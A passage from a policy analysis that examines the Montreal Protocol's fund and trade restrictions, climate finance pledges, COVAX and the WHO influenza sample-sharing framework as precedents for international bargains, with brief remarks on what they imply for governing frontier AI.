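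Paying only the extra cost of switching seems to fail the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C. B then equals C, so even if a state is certain to be paid for complying and certain to lose the payment after a breach, it is no better off for complying. There are two answers to this problem. First, the money pays for compliance itself. A government cannot easily take money to dismantle a CFC production line and keep the line, so q is very low, whereas it can accept a radiotherapy machine from the IAEA and still do as it likes about weapons. Second, staying out of the treaty had its own disadvantages.

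### Trade restrictions and the outside option

Article 4 required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later exports to them. Members also agreed to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs that did not contain them, such as electronic components cleaned with the chemicals, but decided that customs officers could not enforce it. Non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt.

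A small country that imported its CFCs would lose its suppliers if it stayed out of the treaty. A country that exported refrigerators or cars with air conditioning would lose its customers. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the usual example. Each new member left the remaining non-members with fewer countries to trade with, which made staying out more costly.

The loss of trade adds a term to the formula, so a state joins if (p − q) × B + T > C, where T is the value of the trade it gives up by staying outside. Suppose B and C are both 30, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The payment contributes 24, which is less than C. If T is 10, the total rises to 34 and the state joins.

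T was smaller for China and India, which could make CFCs at home and sell them to hundreds of millions of their own consumers. Trade restrictions could not take away this alternative to joining, so money mattered more for them. The trade ban also applies automatically only to non-members, while members that break the rules keep their trading rights unless the others vote to suspend them.

### When members broke the rules

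A ten-member committee examines possible breaches of the treaty and recommends a response, which may be technical help, a warning or the suspension of treaty rights. Its first serious test was Russia, which the treaty classed as a developed country. Russia therefore had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and several of their neighbours told the other treaty members that they would miss the deadline.

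Over Russia's objections, the members asked it for a detailed timetable and tried to limit its CFC exports to former Soviet states. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that pays for environmental projects, offered money to the countries in difficulty on condition that they agreed a timetable with the committee and reported their data. Donors working through the World Bank also paid Russia to close its factories. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late. David Victor, a political scientist who studied the procedure in the 1990s, considered the threat to withhold this money the procedure's most effective tool. These states were short of cash and had no other source of funds for the phase-out, so in the formula p was high and q was low.

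A second breach was harder to deal with. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions of CFC-11, once used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although every country had reported ending production by 2010. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Chinese foam makers told undercover campaigners that they used CFC-11 because it cost less than the legal alternative.

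The fund had already paid China to close its CFC factories, so it had little left to withhold for that promise. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers and tightened inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The other members never formally declared China in breach. The government had probably not approved the illegal production, and public exposure may have been enough to make it act. But it was scientists sampling the air who exposed the production, since the fund's own verification had ended with the projects.

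Something similar may be happening with HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the most common HCFC. Measured emissions exceed reported ones by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The gap in eastern China opened around 2015. At about the same time, a UN carbon market that had paid factories to destroy the gas closed to them, though the treaty's experts call any link speculative. At the 2025 meeting, one delegation wanted a decision to name eastern China, but others had the wording removed. EIA notes that only four developing countries, including China, reported producing HFC-23 in 2024, and three of them reported no emissions.

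Members have penalised a weaker state more readily. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first such suspension in the treaty's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). UN sanctions had earlier obstructed the fund's projects there. Libya, by contrast, returned to compliance. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 members had reported their 2024 data.

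### The current money

Members met in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of this is new, and the other $335 million is unspent money from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The expert panel had estimated that developing countries needed $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed sum covers 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate.

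The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. The panel measured the required cuts from the treaty baselines, which are often higher than actual use. Australia and the United States also complained that the previous round had far exceeded what countries needed, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. About half of the $965 million for 2024–2026 was carried over, mainly because the pandemic had delayed projects. The committee approved $138.2 million of projects in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund, and three years at that rate would cost about $415 million. But the pace is picking up, since the committee approved $111.3 million at a single meeting in 2026. New contributions have also fallen by about a quarter from the previous round, even though the 2030 deadline for HCFCs is approaching.

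The United States has provided roughly a quarter of the fund's money since 1991, according to Schonhardt's *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (2025). At that share, it would owe about $90 million over the next three years. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel money it had already approved for the treaty, and a House Republican spending bill for 2026 contained none, according to E&E News' *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*. Even so, American delegates were still negotiating the fund's size in July 2026. American manufacturers support the treaty because it creates foreign markets for their newer chemicals and equipment, so the fund has a domestic constituency that most aid programmes lack.

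### Why the exchange worked

*Environment and Statecraft* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the most influential explanation. Barrett argues that each country would have gained by letting others protect the ozone layer, but the trade restrictions made joining the treaty the better choice once enough others had joined. The threat of restrictions was credible because a trade ban benefited members by stopping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members hardly ever had to carry out the threat. In Barrett's account, the fund made joining worthwhile for poorer countries, and so made it fair to threaten them with restrictions.

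Critics put more weight on the favourable economics. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that the cuts countries had made by the end of the 1980s were consistent with each pursuing its own interest, so the treaty largely codified what governments already intended to do. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs on its own, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone, and by these estimates the United States was such a member.

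In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson stresses the expert panels, in which engineers from competing firms showed one another that substitutes worked. Only a couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. The largest companies expected to sell the replacements, so they had less reason to resist a phase-out.

These accounts mostly explain different things. Self-interest explains rich countries' early cuts well, but those cuts came before the fund had spent much and reveal little about why India joined. Trade restrictions explain South Korea's case better than China's. Because nearly every country faced the restrictions and the offer of money at about the same time, nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

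AI shares one of these advantages, at least for now, since few companies can build frontier models. It mostly lacks the others. Refrigerator buyers did not care which chemical kept their food cold, so factories could replace the dangerous one and keep the benefit. With AI, the capability that makes a model useful for biology or programming is often the one that makes it dangerous, and no substitute offers the usefulness without the danger. The sums would also be larger. Curl's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for a body that shares AI's benefits is 7 to 70 times what the ozone fund approved in 2025, and climate finance needs far more still.

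Trade restrictions might work for advanced chips, which come from a handful of factories, but not for model weights that people have already downloaded. Violations would also be harder to detect. CFC-11 from illegal workshops in China drifted to monitoring stations in other countries, where scientists could measure it without China's permission. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, although its electricity and chip use may reveal it.

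## Climate finance: the $100 billion pledge and its successor

The ozone fund set each contributor's share by a fixed scale, but rich countries made a much larger promise on climate change without one. At the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, they jointly committed to mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate. Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, backed the figure late in the summit on condition that all large economies, above all China, limited their emissions and let others check the results.

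The agreed wording kept a weaker form of that condition. Rich countries offered the money "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions", meaning cuts in emissions. But governments did not settle what a country had to do to be paid, what kinds of money counted, or how much each contributor owed. In 2015 they extended the goal to 2025, again without setting each contributor's share.

The $100 billion pledge set no national shares, so no single country could be held responsible for a shortfall. In *A fair share of climate finance?* (2021), Colenbrander and colleagues at ODI, a British think tank, divided the $100 billion among rich countries according to national income, population and past emissions, and found that the United States was responsible for most of the gap. But the United States had never accepted that formula or any other. Raman (2026) reports in *Climate Finance Work Programme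 must focus on implementing article 9.1* that developing countries were still asking rich ones to agree on burden-sharing in November 2026.

### What the payers delivered

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has tracked progress toward the goal since 2015 at the donors' request. Its *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* adds up four kinds of money: aid and loans that governments provide directly, the rich countries' share of what development banks and climate funds provide, export credits, and private investment that public money helps attract. The total grew from about $52 billion in 2013 to $80 billion in 2019.

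| Year | OECD total ($ billion) | Distance from the goal ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | −16.7 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | −10.4 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | +15.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | +32.8 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | +36.7 |

Rich countries met the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late, after their climate finance rose 30 per cent in a single year, according to IISD's *Developed countries surpass USD 100 billion in climate finance in 2022*. From 2020 to 2024 they reported $558 billion, $58 billion more than the goal required. But the goal was not indexed to inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 46 per cent between 2009 and 2024, so the record total for 2024 was worth only about $93 billion in 2009 dollars.

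According to Argus Media, climate finance grew in 2024 even though the money governments provided directly fell from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion. Private investment rose from $22.9 billion to $30.5 billion. Raphael Jachnik, who led the OECD's work, told AFP that the fall was partly a return to trend after a sharp rise the year before (Free Malaysia Today, *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*, 2026).

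Loans made up 67 per cent of the public money in 2024 and grants 29 per cent. Development banks and climate funds relied on loans most heavily. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* puts the loan share of their finance at 90 per cent, with only about a quarter of the loans on better-than-market terms. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion, about 7 per cent of the total and less than in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

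### Why Oxfam's count is so much lower

In *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, the charity Oxfam values 2024 climate finance at $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion, at most a third of the official total (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026). Oxfam is trying to measure how much rich countries give up, rather than how much money moves. Governments have never agreed on a definition of climate finance, and Oxfam doesn't accuse the OECD of adding up wrongly.

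The biggest difference is in how loans are counted. Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 1 per cent interest, when it could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere. The interest it gives up is worth about $31 million today. Governments usually report the full $100 million, whereas Oxfam counts only the $31 million, which economists call the grant equivalent, and counts nothing for a loan at the market rate.

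Oxfam also discounts projects that are only partly about climate. If climate is a secondary aim, it counts 30 to 50 per cent of the grant equivalent, so the same loan counts as $9 million to $15 million. Governments choose their own percentages, which Oxfam considers too generous, though this matters less than how they count loans. Oxfam's estimate covers only public finance, so it excludes the private investment.

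Developing countries have disputed the official count from the start. In 2015 India's finance ministry challenged the OECD's first estimate of about $57 billion a year for 2013 and 2014, arguing that the only firm figure available was $2.2 billion.

Neither count measures B, the value of the money to the country that receives it. If a development bank lends a country $100 million for ten years at 5 per cent, and private lenders would have charged 10 per cent, the country is about $31 million better off, even though the bank may have given up nothing. Oxfam's method would record close to zero for this loan, and the official method would record $100 million. The benefit to recipients is therefore probably between the two totals, and well below the one that rich countries quote.

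### The successor goal

At COP29, the yearly conference of countries in the UN climate treaty, held in Baku in November 2024, governments agreed on a successor to the $100 billion pledge for 2026 to 2035. Developed countries are to take the lead in reaching at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The deal also calls on "all actors" to raise at least $1.3 trillion a year from all sources by then, but no one promised to provide that money. After the chair declared the deal adopted, India's delegate objected and called it an optical illusion.

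Like the old goal, the new one does not set national shares. Kowalzig and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how much of the $300 billion developed countries must supply, and whether voluntary contributions between developing countries will count. The new goal counts all development bank lending, whereas the OECD counted only developed countries' share of it towards the old goal. On the OECD's figures for 2024, this change adds $20.8 billion of lending and $6.6 billion of associated private investment, which raises the starting point from about $137 billion to $164 billion without anyone paying more. Reaching $300 billion by 2035 therefore requires growth of about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 7.4 per cent.

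COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, called for funding for adaptation to climate change to triple by 2035. It also set up a two-year work programme on finance. Developing countries wanted the programme to deal only with Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, because that article obliges developed countries to pay. Developed countries insisted that it cover all of Article 9, including the parts under which other countries may contribute voluntarily.

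The same argument took up much of COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. At one point negotiators cut the draft on finance from 11 pages to two and put the whole text in brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, according to Carbon Brief's *Slimmed-down climate finance text lands, with most substance gone* (2026). The version they adopted schedules workshops and reports for 2027 and 2028. In *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, written for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position, Palmuu (2026) calls this a big win but far short of what those countries had asked for.

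At COP31, governments left a proposed $120 billion adaptation target undecided, and the conference's main political statement, the Antalya Pact, collapsed. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the collapse on the EU's fossil fuel demands and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

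Funding for the new goal is in doubt. Most donors' multi-year pledges ran out in 2025, and only five countries have announced new ones, with Britain the only large donor among them. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculates that current pledges amount to $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. This figure counts announcements, not spending, and Germany, France and Japan may still make new pledges. If direct government finance did fall to $11.7 billion and nothing else changed, total climate finance would drop from its 2024 level to about $105 billion. The OECD will not have figures for 2025 before 2027, so donors could fall well short of their promise for two years before official figures showed it.

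### The Green Climate Fund and American elections

Governments agreed in 2010 to create the Green Climate Fund, which is now the largest fund devoted to climate projects in developing countries. Its board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. Like the ozone fund, it depends on replenishments, but no scale determines what each donor should give. Donors pledged about $10 billion in each of its first two rounds and about $13 billion for 2024 to 2027. The fund has no automatic income, unlike the smaller Adaptation Fund, which receives some from carbon trading.

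In 2014 President Obama pledged $3 billion to the first round of the Green Climate Fund, more than any other leader. Congress never voted money specifically for the fund, so the State Department used a general aid account. It paid $500 million in March 2016 and another $500 million in January 2017, three days before Obama left office. President Trump stopped the payments that June, leaving $2 billion unpaid, and made no pledge to the second round. President Biden's government paid $1 billion of that in 2023, and in December that year Vice-President Harris pledged a further $3 billion, subject to Congress providing the money.

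None of that second pledge arrived, so the fund received $2 billion of the $6 billion that two presidents had promised. Early in 2025 the new Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion, and in January 2026 it withdrew the United States from the fund and gave up its board seat.

The same swings affected the country's other climate commitments. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered it out of the UN climate treaty and the UN's scientific panel on climate change. American public climate finance grew from about $1.5 billion in the 2021 budget year to about $11 billion in 2024, but Gabbatiss reports that nobody expects any new pledge.

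The fund could do nothing about this, because a pledge is voluntary until a government signs an agreement to pay, and even then the money may depend on a later vote. The damage was smaller than the American figures might suggest, because several European governments doubled their pledges in 2019, which kept the second round at about the size of the first. The fund's financing passed $3 billion in 2026, another record year, according to the Green Climate Fund's *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026), but that money comes from earlier pledges. The first pledge to the next round came in November from Solomon Islands, a small island state that also receives money from the fund (Green Climate Fund, 2026).

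The fund can withhold money from recipients. In 2024 it ended its support for a forest project in Nicaragua, for which it had approved $64 million, because the project did not meet the fund's rules on protecting local and Indigenous people. But the fund does not cut off a country for missing its emissions target.

### Targets that apply only if money arrives

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. Many developing countries include two targets, one that they promise to meet themselves and a stronger one that applies only if they receive finance, technology or training. An IAEA suspension or an ozone fund penalty cuts support to a country that breaks its commitments, whereas here the recipients make the stronger commitment conditional on support. A country that doesn't receive the support can miss the stronger target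 without breaking a promise.

Pauw and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, analysed 168 of the first national plans and found that most developing countries had attached such conditions. The conditions were often so vague that nobody could tell when payers had met them. Meeting all the conditional targets would also have cost more than the entire $100 billion a year. The UN climate treaty's finance committee later estimated that the needs developing countries have costed in their plans total $455 billion to $584 billion a year up to 2030. The $136.7 billion reported for 2024 is 23 to 30 per cent of that, though developing countries would meet some of the cost themselves.

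The conditional targets matter for the climate, but they are a modest part of the total effort. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2024* estimated that meeting them would cut global emissions in 2030 by about 3 billion tonnes more than the unconditional targets would, or roughly 5 per cent of current emissions.

No one knows how many of these targets donors have financed. Countries seldom estimate the cost of each target, donors pay for projects rather than targets, and no official register links projects to targets. Individual cases are more informative, but they support different conclusions.

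Ecuador made the plainest offer of this kind in 2007, before the Paris Agreement. It proposed to leave a large oil field under the Yasuní national park untouched if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. By 2013 it had received about $13 million. President Correa cancelled the offer, and drilling began in 2016.

By contrast, India promised that half of its electricity-generating capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, "with the help of" technology transfer and cheap international finance. It met the target in 2025, five years early, although it had received far less finance than it had asked for. Solar panels had become so cheap that India wanted them anyway. In the compliance condition, C had fallen so far that B hardly mattered.

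South Africa's case is harder to interpret. In 2021 the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU offered it $8.5 billion over three to five years to help it move away from coal and reach the stronger end of its 2030 emissions target range. Only about 4 per cent of the money was grants, and the United States pulled out in 2025. Eskom, the state power company, postponed the closure of three coal plants to 2030. But South Africa was suffering severe power cuts, which would probably have delayed the closures even if all the money had come on time.

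At COP31, an early draft of the main decision, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), again linked stronger national plans to "adequate, predictable and accessible" support from developed countries, but governments never adopted it. By then 163 countries and other parties had submitted new plans, even though the finance for the previous ones had come late or, for many, not at all.

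### A broken promise or a late one

On one reading, the $100 billion pledge failed and lost rich countries trust that they needed. At COP26 in 2021, governments noted "with deep regret" that the goal had not been met, and the negotiations have been bitter since. Developing countries now ask for details that they agreed to go without in 2009. Hong (2026) reports in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* that in Antalya they objected that they could not plan against "a goal without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking".

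The other reading is that the money came two years late and then exceeded the goal. The 2022 total reached a level the OECD had earlier not expected before 2025. That is a respectable result for a voluntary promise that had no set share for each country and no penalty, and that was made by governments that mostly lost office before it fell due. Even on Oxfam's low estimate, one year of climate finance is more than seven times what the ozone fund has approved since it was created.

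The second reading is right about the volume of money, but it does not show that the pledge worked as a bargain. A government deciding in 2015 whether to promise deeper emissions cuts needed to know what it would receive itself, and it could learn very little about that from a global total. Much of the money that arrived was lent at market rates, which is useful to a middle-income country building wind farms but much less useful to a poor one building sea walls. The recent fall in pledges also makes it harder to treat the delay of 2020 and 2021 as a lapse that payers have since corrected.

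Climate finance has a further weakness under the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, because q is close to p. Donors choose projects for many reasons, including diplomatic ties and the prospect of repayment, and no international body checks a country's emissions record before they pay. A country that ignored its target would therefore receive nearly as much as one that met it. Paying the full $300 billion would raise p and B, but it would raise q almost as much as p.

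Countries that fail to pay face no penalty either. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone, and developed countries made sure the new finance programme would also be "non-punitive", Palmuu reports.

Norway has tried to lower q by paying for results. Starting in 2008, it paid more than $1 billion into a Brazilian fund as deforestation in the Amazon fell. It stopped in 2019 after President Bolsonaro dissolved the committees that ran the fund. Deforestation stayed high until he left office, and Norway resumed payments in 2023 under his successor, Lula da Silva, who wanted to protect the forest. Norway made Indonesia a similar $1 billion offer in 2010. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021 because Norway had still not paid the first $56 million, for emissions cuts that both governments accepted Indonesia had made.

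## Vaccine sharing and the exchange of virus samples for medicines

Covid-19 was a harsher test than climate finance of whether institutions that depend on contributions can deliver what they promise. Climate finance that arrives two years late can still pay for a wind farm, but a vaccine that arrives after the worst wave of a pandemic has lost most of its value. The pandemic also led governments to revisit an older arrangement for influenza, in which countries hand over samples of dangerous viruses and vaccine makers set aside part of their output in return. That arrangement is the closest thing we have to a contract that exchanges a contribution to safety for a benefit.

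### COVAX and the two billion doses

In 2020 nobody knew which experimental Covid-19 vaccines would work, and a country that ordered from a single manufacturer might have ended up with no working vaccine. COVAX, which the WHO ran with Gavi and a research funder called CEPI, was meant to spread that risk. It would sign advance purchase agreements with many manufacturers during trials and share out the vaccines that succeeded. Its target was two billion doses by the end of 2021.

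Richer, "self-financing" members paid part of the price up front from their own budgets, and COVAX guaranteed them enough doses for 20 per cent of their people, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. COVAX planned to buy about 950 million of the two billion doses with this money. Donors paid for 92 poorer countries through a separate fund, which raised over $9.7 billion, according to *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*. In all, 177 countries took part.

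The self-financing members could have given COVAX buying power as well as money. If they had bought mainly through the pool, COVAX would have been the largest customer in the market and manufacturers would have had to serve it early. But members could still sign their own deals with manufacturers, and COVAX encouraged them to treat the pool as insurance. A rich country that bought its own supply kept its place in COVAX, so in the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, q was equal to p and countries gained nothing by forgoing side deals. A ban on side deals might not have helped, since many rich governments would probably have stayed out rather than trust an untried buyer.

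High-income countries reserved 83 per cent of the doses from Pfizer and BioNTech and 73 per cent of Moderna's, according to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*. They bought 5.9 billion doses, more than four per resident. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX only 40 million doses and had delivered little more than one million by mid-May 2021.

COVAX also lacked money when it most needed it. It met its 2020 fundraising target of $2 billion but needed at least $4.6 billion more in 2021 to buy the vaccines that succeeded. Gavi can raise money sooner by selling bonds backed by donors' future payments, a method that some proposals for AI finance would copy. But most of COVAX's cash still arrived after rich countries had signed contracts for the early doses.

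Then COVAX lost its main supplier. It had relied on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, to produce the AstraZeneca vaccine cheaply and in bulk. In late March 2021, as a severe wave of infections began, the Indian government halted large exports, and Serum did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. COVAX had a contract with Serum, but the contract could not stop the government from holding back doses during an emergency at home.

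Deliveries were late from the start. COVAX had expected to ship up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but shipped 38 million, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. By 23 January 2022, three weeks after the deadline, it had allocated 1.68 billion doses and distributed 1.03 billion, about half of its target, according to *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*. *The devil’s in the detail* puts the total at only 344 million at the end of 2021. COVAX could hardly have distributed nearly 700 million doses in the following three weeks, so the lower figure probably dates from the autumn. The total passed 1.7 billion in September 2022, and COVAX had distributed just under two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

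Of the first 700 million COVID-19 vaccine doses administered worldwide, 87 per cent went to people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2 per cent to people in low-income ones. By 15 February 2022, 78.4 per cent of people in high-income countries had been vaccinated, against 55.5 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 10.9 per cent in low-income ones, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*. Limited supply was only part of the reason for this disparity. The poorest countries also had one of the widest gaps between the doses COVAX allocated to them and the doses it distributed. Many lacked cold storage and health workers, and donors often sent vaccines that were about to expire.

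Two modelling studies estimate the lives lost to low and unequal vaccination. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), at Imperial College London, modelled how the virus spread in 185 countries, fitted the model to recorded and excess deaths, and reran it with different levels of vaccination. They estimated that about 599,000 fewer people would have died if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues (2022), at the University of Warwick, modelled sharing more directly by keeping the number of doses the same but distributing them by population instead of by wealth. They estimated that this would have led to 1.3 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021.

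Neither number is precise, because poor countries recorded deaths badly and both models assume that health services could have used the extra doses. Moore and colleagues also had to guess how long rich countries would have kept their restrictions with fewer vaccines. But both estimates are of at least several hundred thousand lives lost. Gavi credits COVAX with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in the 92 poorer countries, a large achievement for a late programme.

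Those 92 countries promised nothing in return for their doses, so COVAX was not an exchange, and it mainly gives evidence about p. Donors eventually supplied nearly everything they had promised. But B, the value of the benefit, fell every month. A government deciding whether to rely on a similar promise will remember how long the doses took to arrive.

### Indonesia's samples and the influenza framework

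Since 1952, laboratories in a WHO network have exchanged influenza viruses free of charge. Scientists use the samples to track how the virus is changing, and vaccine makers use them as starting material. Indonesia, which for years had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, sent its samples until it learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy that vaccine and might not have been able to get any. Early in 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped the shipments and argued that a country has sovereign rights over the viruses found on its territory.

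Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, who would be the first to need a vaccine matched to the local strain. Both sides had a point. But Indonesia had unusual leverage for the poorer party in such a bargain, because richer countries wanted its virus samples and could not easily get them elsewhere. That leverage helped produce the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members adopted unanimously in May 2011 after four years of negotiation.

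Countries now send samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential to the network, whose laboratories share them with one another under a standard contract. Anyone outside the network who wants the viruses must sign a different contract with the WHO. The WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* divides these users into makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs, makers of other products such as diagnostic kits, and everyone else, including universities.

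A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10 per cent of its vaccine to the WHO in a pandemic, reserving at least 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Vaccine makers generally combine donated and reserved doses, according to *Article 10 of zero draft* (2023) by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for wider access to medicines. The contracts promise the WHO a share of "real-time" production, so it should get doses as factories make them instead of waiting behind earlier customers, as COVAX did.

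Companies that use the network also pay the WHO a combined $28 million a year, according to the WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The framework set the sum at half of the network's 2010 running costs, and each company's share depends on what it does and how large it is. Most of the money pays for laboratories, surveillance and planning in countries where these are weak, and a small part is set aside for the next influenza pandemic, according to the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*.

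The companies have mostly paid. By the end of 2017 they had contributed $142 million, and $79 million of it went to strengthening preparedness (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018). The WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total at $350 million, spent partly on support for 86 countries. Full payment from 2012 to 2025 would have brought in $392 million, so the WHO has collected roughly nine-tenths of that, about the same share as the ozone fund. The framework is only a resolution of the WHO's assembly, and no law obliges a company to contribute, but companies that make influenza vaccines need the network. The annual sum has stayed at $28 million, and inflation has reduced its value by more than a quarter. Spread evenly over 86 countries, it would be about $330,000 each a year, about a third of the average for the IAEA's technical cooperation.

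The WHO has signed more than 100 of the contracts, but some are with universities and research institutes, which promise much less than vaccine makers. Together the contracts secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Erin Sparrow and colleagues (2021) estimated that the world's factories could make between 4.15 and 8.31 billion doses of pandemic influenza vaccine in a year. Eleven per cent of that is roughly 460 million to 910 million doses, enough to protect 230 million to 460 million people at two doses each, or 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population.

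No company has yet had to supply vaccine under the framework, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (2026), Anne Huvos describes the framework as the only working arrangement of its kind in public health. That is a fair description of the yearly payments and the sharing of samples, but the 2009 pandemic gives reason for caution about the promised doses. Australia told its vaccine maker then to fill domestic orders before exporting to the United States. The WHO's contracts bind companies, but governments can still block vaccine exports, as India did in 2021.

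The compliance condition applies quite differently to companies and to countries under the framework. A vaccine maker that signs gets access to the viruses and agrees to give up a share of its output in a rare emergency. It is nearly sure to get access if it signs and unlikely to get it otherwise, so p is far above q and signing is well worthwhile.

Countries have much less to lose by breaking their side. The WHO would distribute the vaccine according to need, whether or not a country had shared samples, so q is about the same as p. In 2018 The New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, from American laboratories for more than a year, although the framework expects members to share them quickly. China faced no penalty. Most countries share anyway, probably because sharing is a small burden and a sample from their own outbreak leads to a vaccine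 that suits them. Cutting off vaccine to punish a government for hoarding samples would punish its people and let the disease spread.

Companies' incentive to sign is weakening too. The framework covers physical viruses but not their genetic sequences, which scientists can send by email. In 2013, researchers at the drug company Novartis and their partners built the starting virus for an H7N9 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online, without waiting for a sample. If that becomes routine, q for a company will come close to p, and signing will no longer be worthwhile. Free sequences would then undermine this exchange, as freely downloadable models could undermine an exchange of AI access for safety.

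### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the influenza model to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. Manufacturers would donate at least 10 per cent of their production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for smaller firms. The WHO would then distribute the products by public health risk and need. For a lesser international emergency, the agreement's annex has only to include "options" for access.

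This would be a big improvement on COVAX if it worked. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that is 2.2 billion, more than COVAX's target for the year, and at least half would have been free. But reaching that figure would require every manufacturer to take part, and the agreement does not oblige any of them to.

The Pandemic Agreement left the system for exchanging virus samples for medicines, called pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Article 12 requires every part of the system to start at the same time, so that countries don't have to share viruses first and wait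 for vaccines.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them up to another year. A ninth round ended in Geneva on 13 November without a finished text, and members are now aiming for the May 2027 assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's global health ambassador, was due to become co-chair during that round. She also chairs the board of Unitaid, the fund that receives part of France's airline ticket levy.

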